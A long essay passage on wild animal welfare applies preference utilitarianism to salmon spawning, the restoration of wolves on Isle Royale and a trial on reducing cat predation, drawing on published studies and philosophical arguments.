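The philosopher Oscar Horta based his argument on numbers instead. Browning and Veit describe his example of an Atlantic cod that lays two million eggs, two of which become adults. He supposes that a tenth of the eggs hatch, that each hatchling has a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, and that each sentient one suffers for ten seconds before it dies. The expected suffering is then 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

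Browning and Veit reply that Horta has shown only that most cod have bad lives. Cod as a whole could still have more enjoyment than suffering, they argue, because the survivors live so much longer. They assume that each of the two adults lives for 16 years, or 5,840 days, and rate that life as barely good, at 0.1 out of 100. They rate the hatchlings' 2.3 days of total suffering at the full 100. The adults' enjoyment is then 2 × 5,840 × 0.1 = 1,168, and the hatchlings' suffering is 2.3 × 100, or about 231. Browning and Veit say that enjoyment exceeds suffering by more than eight to one, but their figures give about five to one.

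The result depends heavily on the assumed ten seconds of suffering. If each sentient hatchling suffered for 51 seconds, the total suffering would outweigh the good in the adults' lives, and Browning and Veit also say that starvation can take days. But if the adults' lives rated 1 out of 100, which is still very low, each hatchling would have to suffer for more than eight minutes to outweigh them. I don't think anyone can currently defend one of these inputs over another.

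Browning and Veit also question whether a short life must be a bad one. A fry that lives for a week may explore and eat its fill several times before a predator swallows it, and its death is probably very quick. Ng had simply found it "difficult to imagine" that such a life could be good.

Hecht (2021), in *The importance of considering age when quantifying wild animals' welfare*, proposed a way to replace such guesses with data. His measure, "welfare expectancy", is modelled on life expectancy. If *l*ₓ is the share of newborns that reach age *x* and *w*ₓ is the average welfare of animals of that age, we can write it as

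*W* = *l*₀*w*₀ + *l*₁*w*₁ + *l*₂*w*₂ + …

The days of an animal that dies young may be much better or much worse than an adult's, so its life isn't just a fraction of an adult's life. Hecht therefore wants researchers to pay more attention to the young. A preference theorist could use the same formula, with *w*ₓ standing for preferences satisfied minus preferences thwarted.

The dispute continues. Groff stresses in *How much do wild animals suffer?* that the correction doesn't show that enjoyment outweighs suffering. More recent posts that refer to it include *Most Animals Have Bad Lives*, from August 2025, and *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, from February 2026.

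### Whether satisfying a new preference does any good

Even with perfect data on salmon, preference theorists would disagree about how to add up the preferences involved. Spawning creates hundreds of animals that want food, and a few of them get enough. Some theorists would count the satisfaction of those few in favour of spawning, while others would say it would have been just as good if those few had never existed.

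Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, assumed that only preferences matter to how good a world is, and concluded that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference. On this view, which he called antifrustrationism, frustrated preferences make a world worse, and no world can be better than an empty one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes him as writing, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

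An example in *Empty Universe* (Kazez, 2011) makes this easier to accept. If I trick you into badly wanting marshmallows and then give you lots of them, I don't seem to have done you any favours.

Singer's debit model, in which a new preference is a debit and satisfying it cancels the debit, gives the same final tally. Singer thought the model explained why most people believe it is wrong to have a child who will be miserable for a year or two and then die, but don't believe anyone ought to have a child just because it would be happy. On this model, the miserable child leaves debits that nobody can cancel, while the happy child leaves none. A fry that hatches into a stream without enough food for it is like the miserable child, though it may feel much less.

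Suppose each salmon hatchling has a want not to starve, with a strength of 10, and twelve minor wants, each with a strength of 1, such as shelter or a particular mouthful of food. Suppose too that it satisfies all the minor wants before it dies. If satisfaction counts as a gain, each of the 1,123 doomed hatchlings contributes 12 − 10 = 2, and each of the two survivors contributes 12 + 10 = 22. The total is 2,290, so the spawning was good overall. On antifrustrationism or the debit model, satisfactions add nothing, and the total is −11,230.

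If the hatchlings have no minor wants, the two approaches give nearly the same result, −11,210 and −11,230. The difference between them therefore matters only if young salmon get much of what they want before they die, as Browning and Veit believe.

#### What is wrong with each view

Antifrustrationism implies that an empty world is at least as good as any other. A life in which every wish came true would be no better than no life, and a single disappointment would make it worse than no life. Singer illustrated the same problem in his own debit model by comparing a universe that never contains any sentient life with one in which several billion people have love, friendship and fulfilling work. Kazez adds a universe of happy sheep and points out that, under the debit model, the lifeless universe is better than both.

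McMahan's objection that the debit model leaves no life worth living relies on Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional desires, which matter only if one is going to stay alive, and categorical desires, which give one a reason to stay alive. Wanting a drink is usually conditional, and wanting to write a novel is categorical. McMahan accepts that satisfying a conditional desire often only removes something bad. But we are born without categorical desires and acquire them as we grow up, and he thinks that acquiring and satisfying them must count as a benefit.

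This is a good objection for humans, but the debit model may still hold for salmon. A fry's wishes for food and safety look conditional. In his replies to critics, published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer says it is unclear whether any fish can plan consciously, and an animal that can't plan is unlikely to have a project worth living for.

Someone could still answer that eating is pleasant as well as a relief. McMahan says that drinking water can be intensely pleasurable for someone who is dehydrated enough. If a fry's meals are like that, they have a value that the debit model omits. Singer agrees in the same replies that credits of this kind can outweigh debits.

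If we count only animals that will exist whatever we decide, then a salmon's urge to spawn counts but her possible young do not, even if every one of them were certain to die in agony. Singer and McMahan both reject this view for people because it gives us no reason to avoid creating someone whose life would be nothing but misery.

### Whether fewer births would help

If the problem is that too many animals are born, fertility control is an obvious remedy. Like the release of sterile screwworms, it prevents preferences from arising instead of thwarting them. It looks very attractive on the debit model, because stopping a parent from reproducing creates one debit and avoids more than a thousand.

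If each female laid 75 eggs instead of 7,500, about 11 would hatch. For the population to stay stable, two of those 11 would have to survive to breed, which is 18 per cent, up from less than 0.2 per cent. Survival would improve because each fry would have more food, but a flood or a hard winter can kill fry however few there are. If survival rose less than a hundredfold, the population would shrink and might die out.

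A milder programme would aim for fewer, better-fed animals. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* suggests reducing a population from its carrying capacity to an "optimal population density". *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception* says researchers first need to learn how welfare depends on crowding, whether contraceptives have harmful side effects, and what happens to other species. With salmon, the effect on other species could be large, because the many animals that eat the eggs and fry would need other food.

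Browning and Veit would rather remove the causes of suffering than the animals that suffer, because an animal that never exists can't enjoy anything either. They also warn that the opposite view, if wild lives are mostly bad, makes clearing a forest a kindness to the animals that would have been born there. Other writers have called this implication the "logic of the logger". An antifrustrationist can object to logging's harm to animals already living in the forest, but can't regret the lives it prevents, however good they would have been.

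#### What the parents want

A female salmon digs a nest in the gravel with her tail, lays some of her eggs, buries them, rests, and then starts again a little further on. Spawning can take a week or more and leaves her exhausted, and some Atlantic salmon die afterwards. An animal that works this hard probably wants something badly, and a barrier that kept her from the gravel would frustrate that desire.

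Other methods might not thwart the parent's preference. A treatment that suppressed her urge to spawn would keep that preference from forming, along with those of her young, and might spare her a dangerous effort. If she spawned normally but her eggs were infertile, her preference would be thwarted only if she wants living offspring, as with a screwworm that had mated with a sterile male.

#### Inbreeding

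Letting only a few pairs breed would also cut the number of young, but the next generation would be brothers, sisters and cousins. When relatives mate, their offspring are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. A population with equal numbers of breeding males and females that mate at random loses about 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variation in each generation, where *N* is the number of breeding adults.

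With 500 breeding pairs, *N* is 1,000 and the loss is 0.05 per cent per generation. If only 5 of those pairs bred, *N* would be 10 and the loss would be 5 per cent per generation, or about 40 per cent over ten generations. More of the young would be weak or ill, so a programme meant to prevent frustrated preferences would also cause some.

Letting only one female in a hundred breed produces the same number of hatchlings as cutting every female's fertile eggs to 75. The second option avoids most of the inbreeding because every adult can still be a parent, but it needs a way to make most of a female's eggs infertile without stopping her from spawning.

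## Wolves and moose on Isle Royale: whether people should intervene

Inbreeding helped reduce the number of wolves on Isle Royale, an island national park in Lake Superior, from 50 in 1980 to two in 2018. The US National Park Service then had to decide whether to bring in more. New wolves would kill moose, but without wolves the moose might multiply until many of them starved. The Park Service brought in new wolves, so the wolves there now are on the island because people put them or their ancestors there.

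### The wolves' collapse and return

Moose reached Isle Royale early in the twentieth century, and wolves crossed an ice bridge from the mainland in the late 1940s. Researchers have studied both since 1958. The island has no bears and nobody hunts there, so wolves are the moose's only predators.

According to the Isle Royale Wolf-Moose Project's *An Overview of the Study*, the island's wolves fell from 50 to 14 in the early 1980s, largely because of canine parvovirus, a disease that people had accidentally introduced. With so few wolves, the moose nearly tripled to almost 2,400 by 1996. Then the most severe winter in over a century, an outbreak of ticks and a shortage of food cut their number to 500.

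The wolves recovered only partly, because they all descended from one female and two males. The project's *The Population Biology of Isle Royale Wolves and Moose* describes a spinal deformity found in a third of the island's wolves, compared with about one in 100 wolves in healthy populations. In 1997 a male crossed the ice from Canada and brought new genes. Within a decade, he and his offspring made up seven of the eight breeding wolves, and he had fathered many pups with his own daughter. In *The far-reaching effects of genetic process in a keystone predator species*, Hoy, Hedrick and colleagues attribute a rise in the wolves' killing of moose to the new genes and a later fall to the inbreeding that followed.

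Three wolves, including one of the population's few young females, fell into a flooded mine shaft in the winter of 2011–12. By 2018, only two wolves remained, a father and daughter who were also half-siblings, according to the National Park Service's *Why Relocate Wolves to Isle Royale?* New wolves were unlikely to walk to the island because a warming climate had made ice bridges rarer.

Meanwhile the moose population was growing by about 22 per cent a year. Michigan Public (2017) reported an estimate of more than 1,600 moose, a population that might double in three or four years. Rolf Peterson, who helps lead the wolf–moose study, warned that if growth continued for several more years, severe winters could kill moose in catastrophic numbers.

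The National Park Service's *Record of Decision* (June 2018) compared four options: do nothing, introduce 20 to 30 wolves within three years, introduce fewer at first but keep adding more for at least 20 years, or wait for stronger evidence that wolves were needed. The Park Service chose the second and moved 19 wolves to the island in 2018 and 2019. The moose population peaked at about 2,000 in 2019 and has declined since.

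| Winter | Wolves | Moose |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | About 1,600 |
| 2022 | 28 | About 1,360 |
| 2023 | 31 | About 980 |
| 2024 | 30 | 840 |
| 2026 | 37 | 524 |

Michigan Tech's *Isle Royale Wolf Population Nears Historic High as Moose Numbers Plummet* (2026) reports that the 2026 survey found three packs of at least ten wolves each. Wolves had killed about 24 per cent of the moose in a year, and for the first time in the study's history the researchers saw no calves during the moose count. In *Ecological Studies of Wolves on Isle Royale 2025-2026*, Hoy, Peterson and Vucetich (2026) attribute the decline in moose mainly to six years in which too few calves survived, and partly to predation on older moose.

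The new wolves may have the same genetic problem as the old ones. *Isle Royale wolves inbred but likely to survive, study says* (Herberg, 2026) reports that the population has a better than 80 per cent chance of lasting 20 years but is already inbred. An ice bridge formed for about two weeks in early 2026. Researchers saw no wolf cross it, but Peterson told WTIP that DNA from droppings might eventually reveal a newcomer (*Researchers see similar trend of declining moose in Isle Royale's winter survey*, 2026).

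### Who is thwarted under each policy

The four options in 2018 did not include culling moose. National Parks Traveler reported that the Park Service had originally planned to address the management of both moose and wolves, so a fair comparison should include shooting moose as well as restoring wolves and doing nothing.

| Policy | Whose preferences it mainly thwarts | Whose preferences it mainly satisfies |
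|---|---|---|
| Restore wolves | Moose that wolves kill; wolves that people catch and move | Wolves born on the island; moose that survive with more to eat; people who want wolves there |
| Cull moose | Moose that rangers shoot; people who object to shooting in the park | Moose that survive with more to eat |
| Do nothing | Moose that starve; people who want wolves there | Moose that live longer without wolves; people who want the island left alone |

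#### Restoring wolves

Moose suffer most of the harm from restoring wolves. Wolves killed roughly 130 to 200 moose in the latest year, not counting the youngest calves, based on a loss of 24 per cent from a population of between 524 and 840 during the last two years.

The move also thwarted the wolves' own preferences. The plan allowed staff to catch them with nets fired from helicopters, darts, foot traps or snares, and to release them on the island with no time to settle in. The National Park Service's *Isle Royale Wolf Relocation* reports that one female, F003, walked back to the mainland over the ice. This suggests she preferred the mainland, though one crossing doesn't show what she was looking for. Wolves also kill each other. *Ecological Studies of Wolves on Isle Royale* (Hoy, Peterson and Vucetich, 2024) describes a young female found floating near the shore in 2023 with deep puncture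 wounds in her neck, probably from other wolves.

The benefit to wolves is less clear. Only two lived on the island in 2018, and the 19 that people moved there already had somewhere to live. Most of the 37 wolves alive in 2026 would never have existed without the introduction. If we count only animals that would exist whatever we decide, restoring wolves satisfied hardly any wolves' preferences, and its justification has to come from the preferences of the surviving moose, scavengers such as foxes and ravens, and people. If we also count new lives, the pleasures of the 37 wolves matter, but the theorist must also count the moose that would have been born if the herd had stayed larger.

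#### Culling moose

A cull would kill about as many moose as the wolves would. If a population of 1,000 moose would otherwise grow by 22 per cent in a year, rangers would have to kill 220 to keep it steady. A good shot kills a moose almost at once, whereas wolves may chase and wound it first. Rangers could also choose old and sick moose, though they might judge a moose's condition less accurately than a pack that tests it in a chase.

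#### Doing nothing

Without wolves or a cull, winter and hunger would limit the moose. The crash of 1996 reduced them by about 1,900. The Park Service expected 30 wolves to kill 210 moose a year, so they would take about nine years to kill that many. Someone adding up preferences would also have to weigh the hunger of the crash against the years before it, when moose lived longer and raised more calves.

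#### What people want

A preference utilitarian also has to count the preferences of people who care about the island. Some want wolves there, while others want nobody to manage it. The Wildlife Society's *NPS indicates plans to relocate wolves to Isle Royale* quotes Franz Camenzind of the advocacy group Wilderness Watch, who wanted "nature's forces" to shape the island's future. According to an agency report quoted in the National Park Service's *Making Management Decisions*, such disputes last because they often have "a values conflict that science cannot resolve" at their core.

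The Park Service's reasoning also contains a conflict of values. It accepted that wolves would harm individual moose but expected the moose population to become healthier. For a preference theorist, a healthier population matters only if the moose in it live better lives.

### When predation replaces another death

A moose that wolves kill in January loses very little if it would have starved in February. Let *r* be the share of the wolves' victims that would have starved within a month, and suppose the others would have lived *y* more years. The average loss, in years, is

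*r* × 1/12 + (1 − *r*) × *y*.

If *y* is four, the average loss is four years if none of the victims would have starved, about two years if half would have, and less than six months if nine in ten would have. Starvation can also be slow, so wolves might spare some moose a worse death.

Ecologists call predation compensatory when it takes animals that would have died anyway, or when the survivors make up for the losses by having more young. They call it additive when the animals killed would otherwise have lived and bred. The Isle Royale Wolf-Moose Project reports that predation on the island was strongly additive over several decades. For each extra 1 per cent of the moose that wolves killed in a year, the herd's growth rate fell by about 1 percentage point, so most of the moose killed were probably not about to starve.

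The moose that wolves kill did not necessarily have long lives ahead of them. Wolves strongly avoid moose aged two to nine and disproportionately kill calves and older animals. Many of the older ones have arthritis, diseased jaws or too little food. A twelve-year-old moose with bad joints might have survived this winter without wolves and died in the next. Its death would count as additive in the yearly figures, though it lost only a year of life. A calf might lose much more, but calves have the lowest survival rate, so its expected loss is less than a full moose lifetime.

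Each year researchers search for dead moose and examine the remains. The results that Hoy and colleagues give for 2021 to 2023 include many deaths from hunger:

| Year | Moose examined | Killed by wolves | Died of malnutrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 59% | 30% |
| 2022 | 76 | 48% | 46% |
| 2023 | 26 | 92% | 4% |

Hunger killed about 35 of the moose that researchers examined in 2022, but only one in 2023. Wolves probably helped to end the food shortage by reducing the herd, but starvation in 2021 and 2022 also reduced it. The 2023 sample is also small. The figures are consistent with wolves having prevented many deaths from hunger, but we can't calculate the number from them.

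Wolves that kill one moose may also keep another alive. In a herd at carrying capacity, as in a crowded salmon stream, another animal can survive on the food the dead one would have eaten. For a preference utilitarian, the second moose's gain can cancel the first one's loss, even though the first would have lived if it had won the competition for food.

This argument for wolves was much stronger in 2018, when moose numbers were rising towards a likely crash, than it is now. The herd is only a quarter of its peak size, and few moose seem to have starved since 2022, yet wolves are killing an unusually large share of them. In the long-term data too, wolves kill the largest share of the moose when moose are scarcest, which is usually when the fewest would otherwise starve.

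### How strongly wolves change the vegetation

The Park Service also hoped that fewer moose would let the forest recover, which would give later moose more to eat. Ecologists call it a trophic cascade when a predator benefits plants by reducing the number of plant-eaters or changing where they feed. Plant recovery matters to preference-based ethics, even though plants have no preferences, because it affects animals that do.

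The best-known example of this effect is in Yellowstone National Park, where people reintroduced wolves in the 1990s, but its size there is disputed. William Ripple of Oregon State University led a 2025 study of willows at 25 streamside sites. According to the Conservation Biology Institute's *Wolves Transform Yellowstone's Landscape*, the study found that the volume of the willows' crowns increased by 1,500 per cent between 2001 and 2020, and the researchers attributed this to the return of wolves and other large predators, which had reduced browsing by elk.

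Growth sounds larger when measured by volume than by height. If a willow keeps its shape and grows to two and a half times its original height, its volume becomes about 16 times as large, an increase of about 1,500 per cent. In IFLScience's *Yellowstone's Wolves and the Controversy Racking Ecologists Right Now*, Ripple defended volume as a good way to capture a plant's size and growth.

MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues, in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade*, also objected that Ripple's team had used a circular model to calculate volume from height, and had compared plots that didn't match from year to year. Calculating volume from height guarantees a close relationship between the two, so that relationship is no evidence about wolves. SciTechDaily's *Did Wolves Really Transform Yellowstone?* adds that the scientists who had collected the willow data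 over two decades found only weak effects in 2024. MacNulty, Brice and colleagues (2025), in *Overstating trophic cascade strength following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone*, made a similar complaint about another team's results. The dispute is about the size of the effect, and even a weak effect would count as a trophic cascade.

Balsam fir on Isle Royale hasn't recovered even though the moose population has fallen by three-quarters. Fir makes up about half of a moose's winter diet. Michigan Tech reports that young firs grew an average of 2.7 centimetres in the latest year, the least on record, compared with about 20 in years of light browsing. Heavy browsing in earlier years had broken or killed many saplings, and an insect, the spruce budworm, did further damage. Of 479 mature firs that researchers tagged in one area in 1988, only 27 were alive in 2023, leaving few trees there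 to produce seed.

The forest may need more time. But anyone who justifies the killing of moose on the grounds that future moose will have better food should discount that benefit, because it is late and uncertain.

### Intervening where it reduces harm

Consequentialists judge an act by its results, and many think people should prevent predation if they can do so without causing greater harm. When a reader asked Singer about this in 1973, he answered that interfering with predators might well increase suffering in the long run, but that he would support it if he expected the outcome to be better overall.

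Events on Isle Royale support his caution. In 2018 the Park Service suggested that moose numbers might begin to fall after about five years of wolf predation. By the winter of 2022, they were already about a third below their peak. The Isle Royale Wolf-Moose Project compares the accuracy of its predictions to that of long-term forecasts for the weather and financial markets. But deciding to do nothing also requires a forecast, in this case of how many moose would starve and when, so caution doesn't automatically favour it.

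The philosopher Steve Sapontzis argued in *Predation* (1984) that we ought to prevent predation when we can do so without causing as much suffering as we prevent. He rejected critics' view that such a duty is obviously absurd. On Isle Royale, people only had to refrain from importing wolves to fulfil it. But Sapontzis's condition would still require them to do something about starvation, such as culling the moose or giving them contraceptives.

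The economist Tyler Cowen made a more modest proposal in *Policing Nature* (2003), that people should at least stop subsidising carnivores. The wolf relocation was an especially clear subsidy, because people caught wolves, moved them to an island full of prey and planned to kill up to 24 moose to feed them while they settled. Cowen's proposal assumes that prey do better without the subsidy, which is doubtful for a herd about to outgrow its food, so the proposal fits the present herd better than the herd of 2018.

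In his newspaper essay *The Meat Eaters* (2010), McMahan argued that we would have a reason to let carnivorous species die out gradually if this reduced suffering without causing an ecological disaster, though he stressed how little we know about whether it would. The usual objection is that ending predation means harming predators, but in 2018 the wolves on Isle Royale were disappearing without anyone killing them. On McMahan's argument, people who wanted to restore the wolves needed to show that their absence would be worse. The forecast of mass starvation among the moose was some evidence of that, but it didn't show that restoring wolves was better than culling moose.

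#### Comparing wolves with rifles

The lion-year calculation compared a predator's life with the years its prey lost. If wolves and rangers would kill the same number of moose at the same ages, the moose lose the same number of years either way. The comparison then depends only on how the moose die and on the lives of the wolves.

Let *S* be the suffering of a moose that wolves kill, *G* the suffering of one that a ranger shoots, and *W* the net good in a year of a wolf's life. The Park Service expected 30 wolves to kill 210 moose a year. On those figures, restoring wolves is better than a cull if 30*W* is greater than 210 × (*S* − *G*), or

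*W* > 7 × (*S* − *G*).

Having wolves kill the moose is better than shooting them only if a year of a wolf's life contains more good than the extra suffering in seven moose deaths. If being shot causes almost no suffering and being killed by wolves causes half an hour of terror and pain, the extra suffering is three and a half hours per wolf per year, which the good in the wolf's life could easily outweigh. If shooting often leaves wounded moose to die slowly, it may cause as much suffering as wolves do (*G* may be as large as *S*), and having wolves is then better whenever their lives are good at all.

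That result depends on counting wolves that exist only because of the policy. If they don't count, *W* drops out of the comparison and culling is better whenever *S* is greater than *G*, unless people's wishes reverse the result. So the choice between wolves and culling may depend more on whether creating a satisfied wolf does any good than on anything about moose.

### Whether animal rights require people to police nature

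The Scottish philosopher David Ritchie raised this problem in *Natural Rights* (1894). If animals have rights, he asked, shouldn't we protect the weak ones from the strong? He suggested we might have to execute blackbirds and thrushes for eating worms, or lock them up and feed them a vegetarian diet. Ritchie meant this to show that the idea of animal rights is absurd.

The American philosopher Tom Regan gave the standard reply in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He argued that only a moral agent, a being able to judge and control its conduct by moral reasons, can violate a right. A wolf isn't one, so it doesn't violate a moose's rights by killing it. Regan concluded that wildlife managers should mainly keep people from harming wild animals and otherwise let them be.

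Of the three policies on Isle Royale, only doing nothing fits Regan's view. A cull kills moose that have threatened nobody. Restoring wolves means trapping healthy animals for the sake of an ecosystem, and killing moose to feed them would be worse still. An animal's right not to be treated as a mere means is no weaker when its species keeps a forest healthy. So Regan's view rules out the policy most conservationists favoured, though for a different reason from Cowen's.

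The philosopher Dale Jamieson objected in 1990 that people can have a duty to help even when nobody's rights are being violated. If a boulder is rolling towards a hiker, we ought to shout, though the boulder is not a moral agent. By the same reasoning, the wolf's innocence doesn't settle whether we should help the moose. Regan later answered that wild animals are generally competent to live without our help, and that we respect this competence by leaving them alone. That is plausible for a healthy moose facing a wolf, but much less so for a moose on an island with no food left, since its skills can't provide any.

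The British philosopher Stephen Clark took a middle position in *The Rights of Wild Things* (1979). He thought we should defend animals against large or unusual dangers when we can, but not try to regulate all their dealings with each other. Wolves are an ordinary danger to moose on most of the mainland. The winter of 1996 was unusual, so Clark's principle might have supported bringing in food, although well-fed moose would have produced more calves and a larger crisis later. The arrival of 19 wolves is harder to classify. Wolves had killed few moose on the island in the years before, so the new wolves were an unfamiliar danger to most of the herd, and people had created it.

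In *Predation Catch-22* (2018), the philosopher Julius Kapembwa treated predation as a potentially fatal problem for animal rights theory, and distinguished the rights of prey, predators and would-be rescuers. These distinctions apply on Isle Royale, where a moose may have a right not to be shot by rangers but no claim against a wolf. If the moose has no right to be rescued, a ranger who drives a wolf away from it may wrong the wolf. A ranger may also be free to help the moose without being obliged to.

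The wolf and the moose still have preferences that cannot both be satisfied. Regan's theory avoids choosing between them because, like the ban on thwarting others, it mainly restricts what people do. Its weakness is that it gives little guidance to a park manager who may already share responsibility for the situation. People brought parvovirus to the island, and a warming climate reduced the ice. If people owe compensation for this, it is unclear who could receive it, since the wolves that suffered are dead and the wolves that people moved to the island had lost nothing.

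### Valuing predation as part of a whole

Environmental holists think species or ecosystems matter in themselves, not only because of the animals in them. Many start from the American forester Aldo Leopold, who wrote in 1949 that an act is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". The philosopher J. Baird Callicott defended this "land ethic" in *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980). He argued that an individual animal's worth depends on its effect on the community, and that killing deer may be a duty where their numbers threaten the land.

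On Callicott's early view, either bringing in wolves or culling moose could be right for Isle Royale, and doing nothing would be wrong if the moose were destroying the forest. A moose's wish to escape would not count in its own right. Regan called such views "environmental fascism" because they seem to allow the sacrifice of any individual, including a human, for the good of the whole. Callicott later replied that the land ethic adds to our duties to other people and doesn't replace them, which protects humans from being culled but not moose.

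It is also unclear which policy would keep the island stable. The National Park Service expected wolves to reduce fluctuations in the moose population. The Isle Royale Wolf-Moose Project concludes from its long-term data that wolves make moose numbers less stable, because they kill a larger share of the herd as it shrinks. The island has no obvious original state to restore, since moose have lived there for little more than a century, roughly the first 40 years of it without wolves.

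Holmes Rolston, another American philosopher, valued predation for what it produces. The moose's death feeds the wolf, and over many generations each species becomes faster or more alert because of the other. In the early 1980s, an eye infection blinded many of Yellowstone's bighorn sheep, and hundreds died. Rolston approved of the park managers' refusal to treat them, because he thought people should leave natural selection to work. His view supports both sides on Isle Royale. The island loses something valuable without predation, but bringing in wolves by helicopter or boat interferes with nature. A follower of Rolston could say that people were repairing damage they had caused, but that depends on how much of the wolves' decline was their fault.

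A preference theorist can accept that predation helped to make moose fast and still deny that it benefits the moose being eaten, which gains nothing from its own death even though it may owe its long legs to the deaths of its ancestors.

#### Everett's attempt to reconcile the two sides

The philosopher Jennifer Everett tried to combine concern for individual animals with respect for nature in *Environmental Ethics, Animal Welfarism, and the Problem of Predation* (2001). She rejected critics' claim that anyone who cares about animal suffering must either stop predators or regard nature as morally defective. She argued that caring about a deer includes caring that it can live according to its nature, which deer would not do if people generally protected them from predators.

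The argument is strongest against extreme protection. Moose kept in pens and fed by hand would be safe but unable to do much of what they want to do. The argument is weaker on Isle Royale, where moose without wolves still roamed, fed, mated and fought for decades, and seem to have lacked only the danger. As Dawkins observed about capture by a predator, something can be entirely natural without the animal wanting it.

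More recent work, including Katz's in 2025, has brought wild animal suffering into the discussion of conservation. To take suffering seriously, conservationists would need to know how animals live and die as well as how many there are. The Isle Royale researchers already have some of this information. Hoy and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined the skeletons of more than 2,000 adult moose that died between 1958 and 2021 for gum disease, arthritis and bone loss. Researchers could use such records to find out whether moose in a smaller herd live with less pain, which would test the Park Service's claim about a healthier population in terms of the welfare of individual moose.

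### Whether the conflict troubles other theories less

Predation creates a conflict for any theory on which each animal's good counts, including hedonism. Rights theorists face it too if they hold that animals have a right to assistance, because protecting a moose may mean starving a wolf. Holists avoid the conflict only by giving no independent weight to the individual's good, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks a moose's suffering matters to the moose.

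Preference utilitarianism has a difficulty here that its rivals largely avoid, because it has to count what people want for the island, including people who will never go there. If a million people each want wolves on Isle Royale with a strength of 0.01, their wishes add up to 10,000. If 200 moose each want to escape being killed with a strength of 10, their wishes add up to only 2,000. The people's wishes outweigh those of the moose, although no single person cares much about the outcome. A hedonist would count only the pleasure people got from knowing about the wolves, and Regan wouldn't let any number of mild wishes override a right.

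A preference theorist could count only each individual's preferences about its own life. Under that rule, a visitor's wish to hear a wolf howl would still count, but a stranger's wish that the island have wolves, or that people leave it alone, would not.

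## Cats and their prey: changing the food or the predator

Every policy on Isle Royale satisfied some animals at the expense of others. People wouldn't have to choose between predator and prey if they could give the predator what it wants in some other way. Domestic cats are a good test case. Like lions, they are obligate carnivores, but a pet cat that kills a bird has usually been fed by its owner that day. Researchers can therefore change what a cat eats, or how much it plays, and see whether it catches fewer animals.

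### A trial with 355 cats

Cecchetti, Crowley and colleagues (2021), in *Provision of High Meat Content Food and Object Play Reduce Predation*, reported a trial in south-west England with 219 households whose cats regularly brought home wild animals. The owners recorded every catch for seven weeks in the spring of 2019, took a week to introduce one change, and then recorded catches for five more weeks. A control group changed nothing. Each of the other groups did one of the following:

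- replaced the cat's usual food with the same amount of a grain-free food whose protein came mainly from meat
- played with the cat for at least five minutes a day, letting it stalk a toy bird on a rod and then catch and kick a toy mouse
- put the cat's dry food in a puzzle feeder, which makes the cat work to get the food out
- fitted a Birdsbesafe, a brightly patterned collar cover that makes the cat easier for birds to see
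- fitted a collar with a bell

| Change | All prey brought home | Mammals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat-rich food | −36% | −33% | −44% |
| Play | −25% | −35% | No clear change |
| Puzzle feeder | +33% | +49% | No clear change |
| Collar cover | No clear change | No clear change | −42% |
| Bell | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

These percentages allow for the change in the control group. Cats in the food group, for example, each brought home roughly 0.18 animals a day before the change in food and 0.12 after it, a fall of about a third, while the control cats' rate rose by about 8 per cent. The plausible range for the effect of the food is a fall of 21 to 49 per cent. For play it is a fall of 5 to 40 per cent, so the benefit of play is less certain.

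The owners knew which change they had made, and those who had switched to better food may have recorded fewer catches because they expected fewer. They also saw only what the cats brought home. In two small studies that put cameras on cats, the cats brought back only about a fifth of what they caught. If the new food made cats leave more prey in the fields, the records would look the same as if the cats had hunted less. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely.

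The result for play also conflicts with other evidence. *What the Cat Dragged in*, a study of British pet cats, mentions research in which play increased predation, and suggests that play may relieve the desire to hunt in some cats while improving the hunting skills of others.

### Hunger and the urge to hunt

The owners in the food group didn't give their cats more to eat, so the change in hunting probably had little to do with calories. The cats may have been hunting partly for something missing from their usual food. The researchers can't say what it was, because the new food differed in several ways. It contained freshly prepared meat and no grain or rendered meat.

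Play provides no nutrients, yet it reduced the catch of mammals by about as much as the food did. This suggests that some hunting comes from a wish to stalk and catch things, whatever the cat has eaten. A cat that also hunts for nutrients has at least two preferences, and its owner can satisfy both without the cat catching a mouse.

But the two preferences affect each other. Earlier experiments found that hungry cats are keener to play as well as to hunt. The puzzle feeder may have increased hunting because cats that couldn't easily get their food became hungry or frustrated.

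Nobody in the trial combined the new food with play. If the two effects were independent, cats given both would still bring home about half their usual catch (0.64 × 0.75 = 0.48). Longer play or better food might reduce the catch further, but some cats may want live prey in particular.

A preference theorist would want to know whether the play changed what the cats wanted or satisfied the same desire in another way. EcoWatch's *Play With Your Cats and Feed Them Meat to Save Wildlife* quotes Robbie McDonald, one of the researchers, as saying that owners "can change what the cats themselves want to do". But the press release from the University of Exeter (2021) describes play as an outlet for predatory behaviour, which implies that the cat wants the same thing as before and gets it from a toy. On either account the cat loses nothing, whereas a collar cover protects birds by making the cat fail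 at something it still wants to do.

Food may make a larger difference to cats that have no regular meals. *Evaluating the Effects of Managed Free-Roaming Cat Populations on Prey* describes a pilot study of 122 cats on a rural property in Canada. After people there began neutering the free-roaming cats and feeding them regularly, chemical markers in the cats' fur shifted from a pattern typical of wild prey towards that of indoor cats. But nearby mink farms closed over the same period, which removed a supply of raw mink feed, so the study can't isolate the effect of regular meals.

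### Meat without slaughter

Meat-rich food saves wild animals, but farm animals have to be killed to make it. An owner who buys chicken to protect mice moves part of the conflict to a farm. Removing the conflict would require food that satisfies the cat and can be made without killing animals.

Cats could in principle be fed without meat, because they need particular nutrients rather than particular ingredients. But their requirements are strict. They can't make enough taurine, an amino acid found in meat, and without it their retinas degenerate and their hearts weaken. A cat that gets no arginine, another amino acid, can die within hours because ammonia builds up in its blood. When cats can choose their food, they get about 52 per cent of their energy from protein, 36 per cent from fat and only 12 per cent from carbohydrate.

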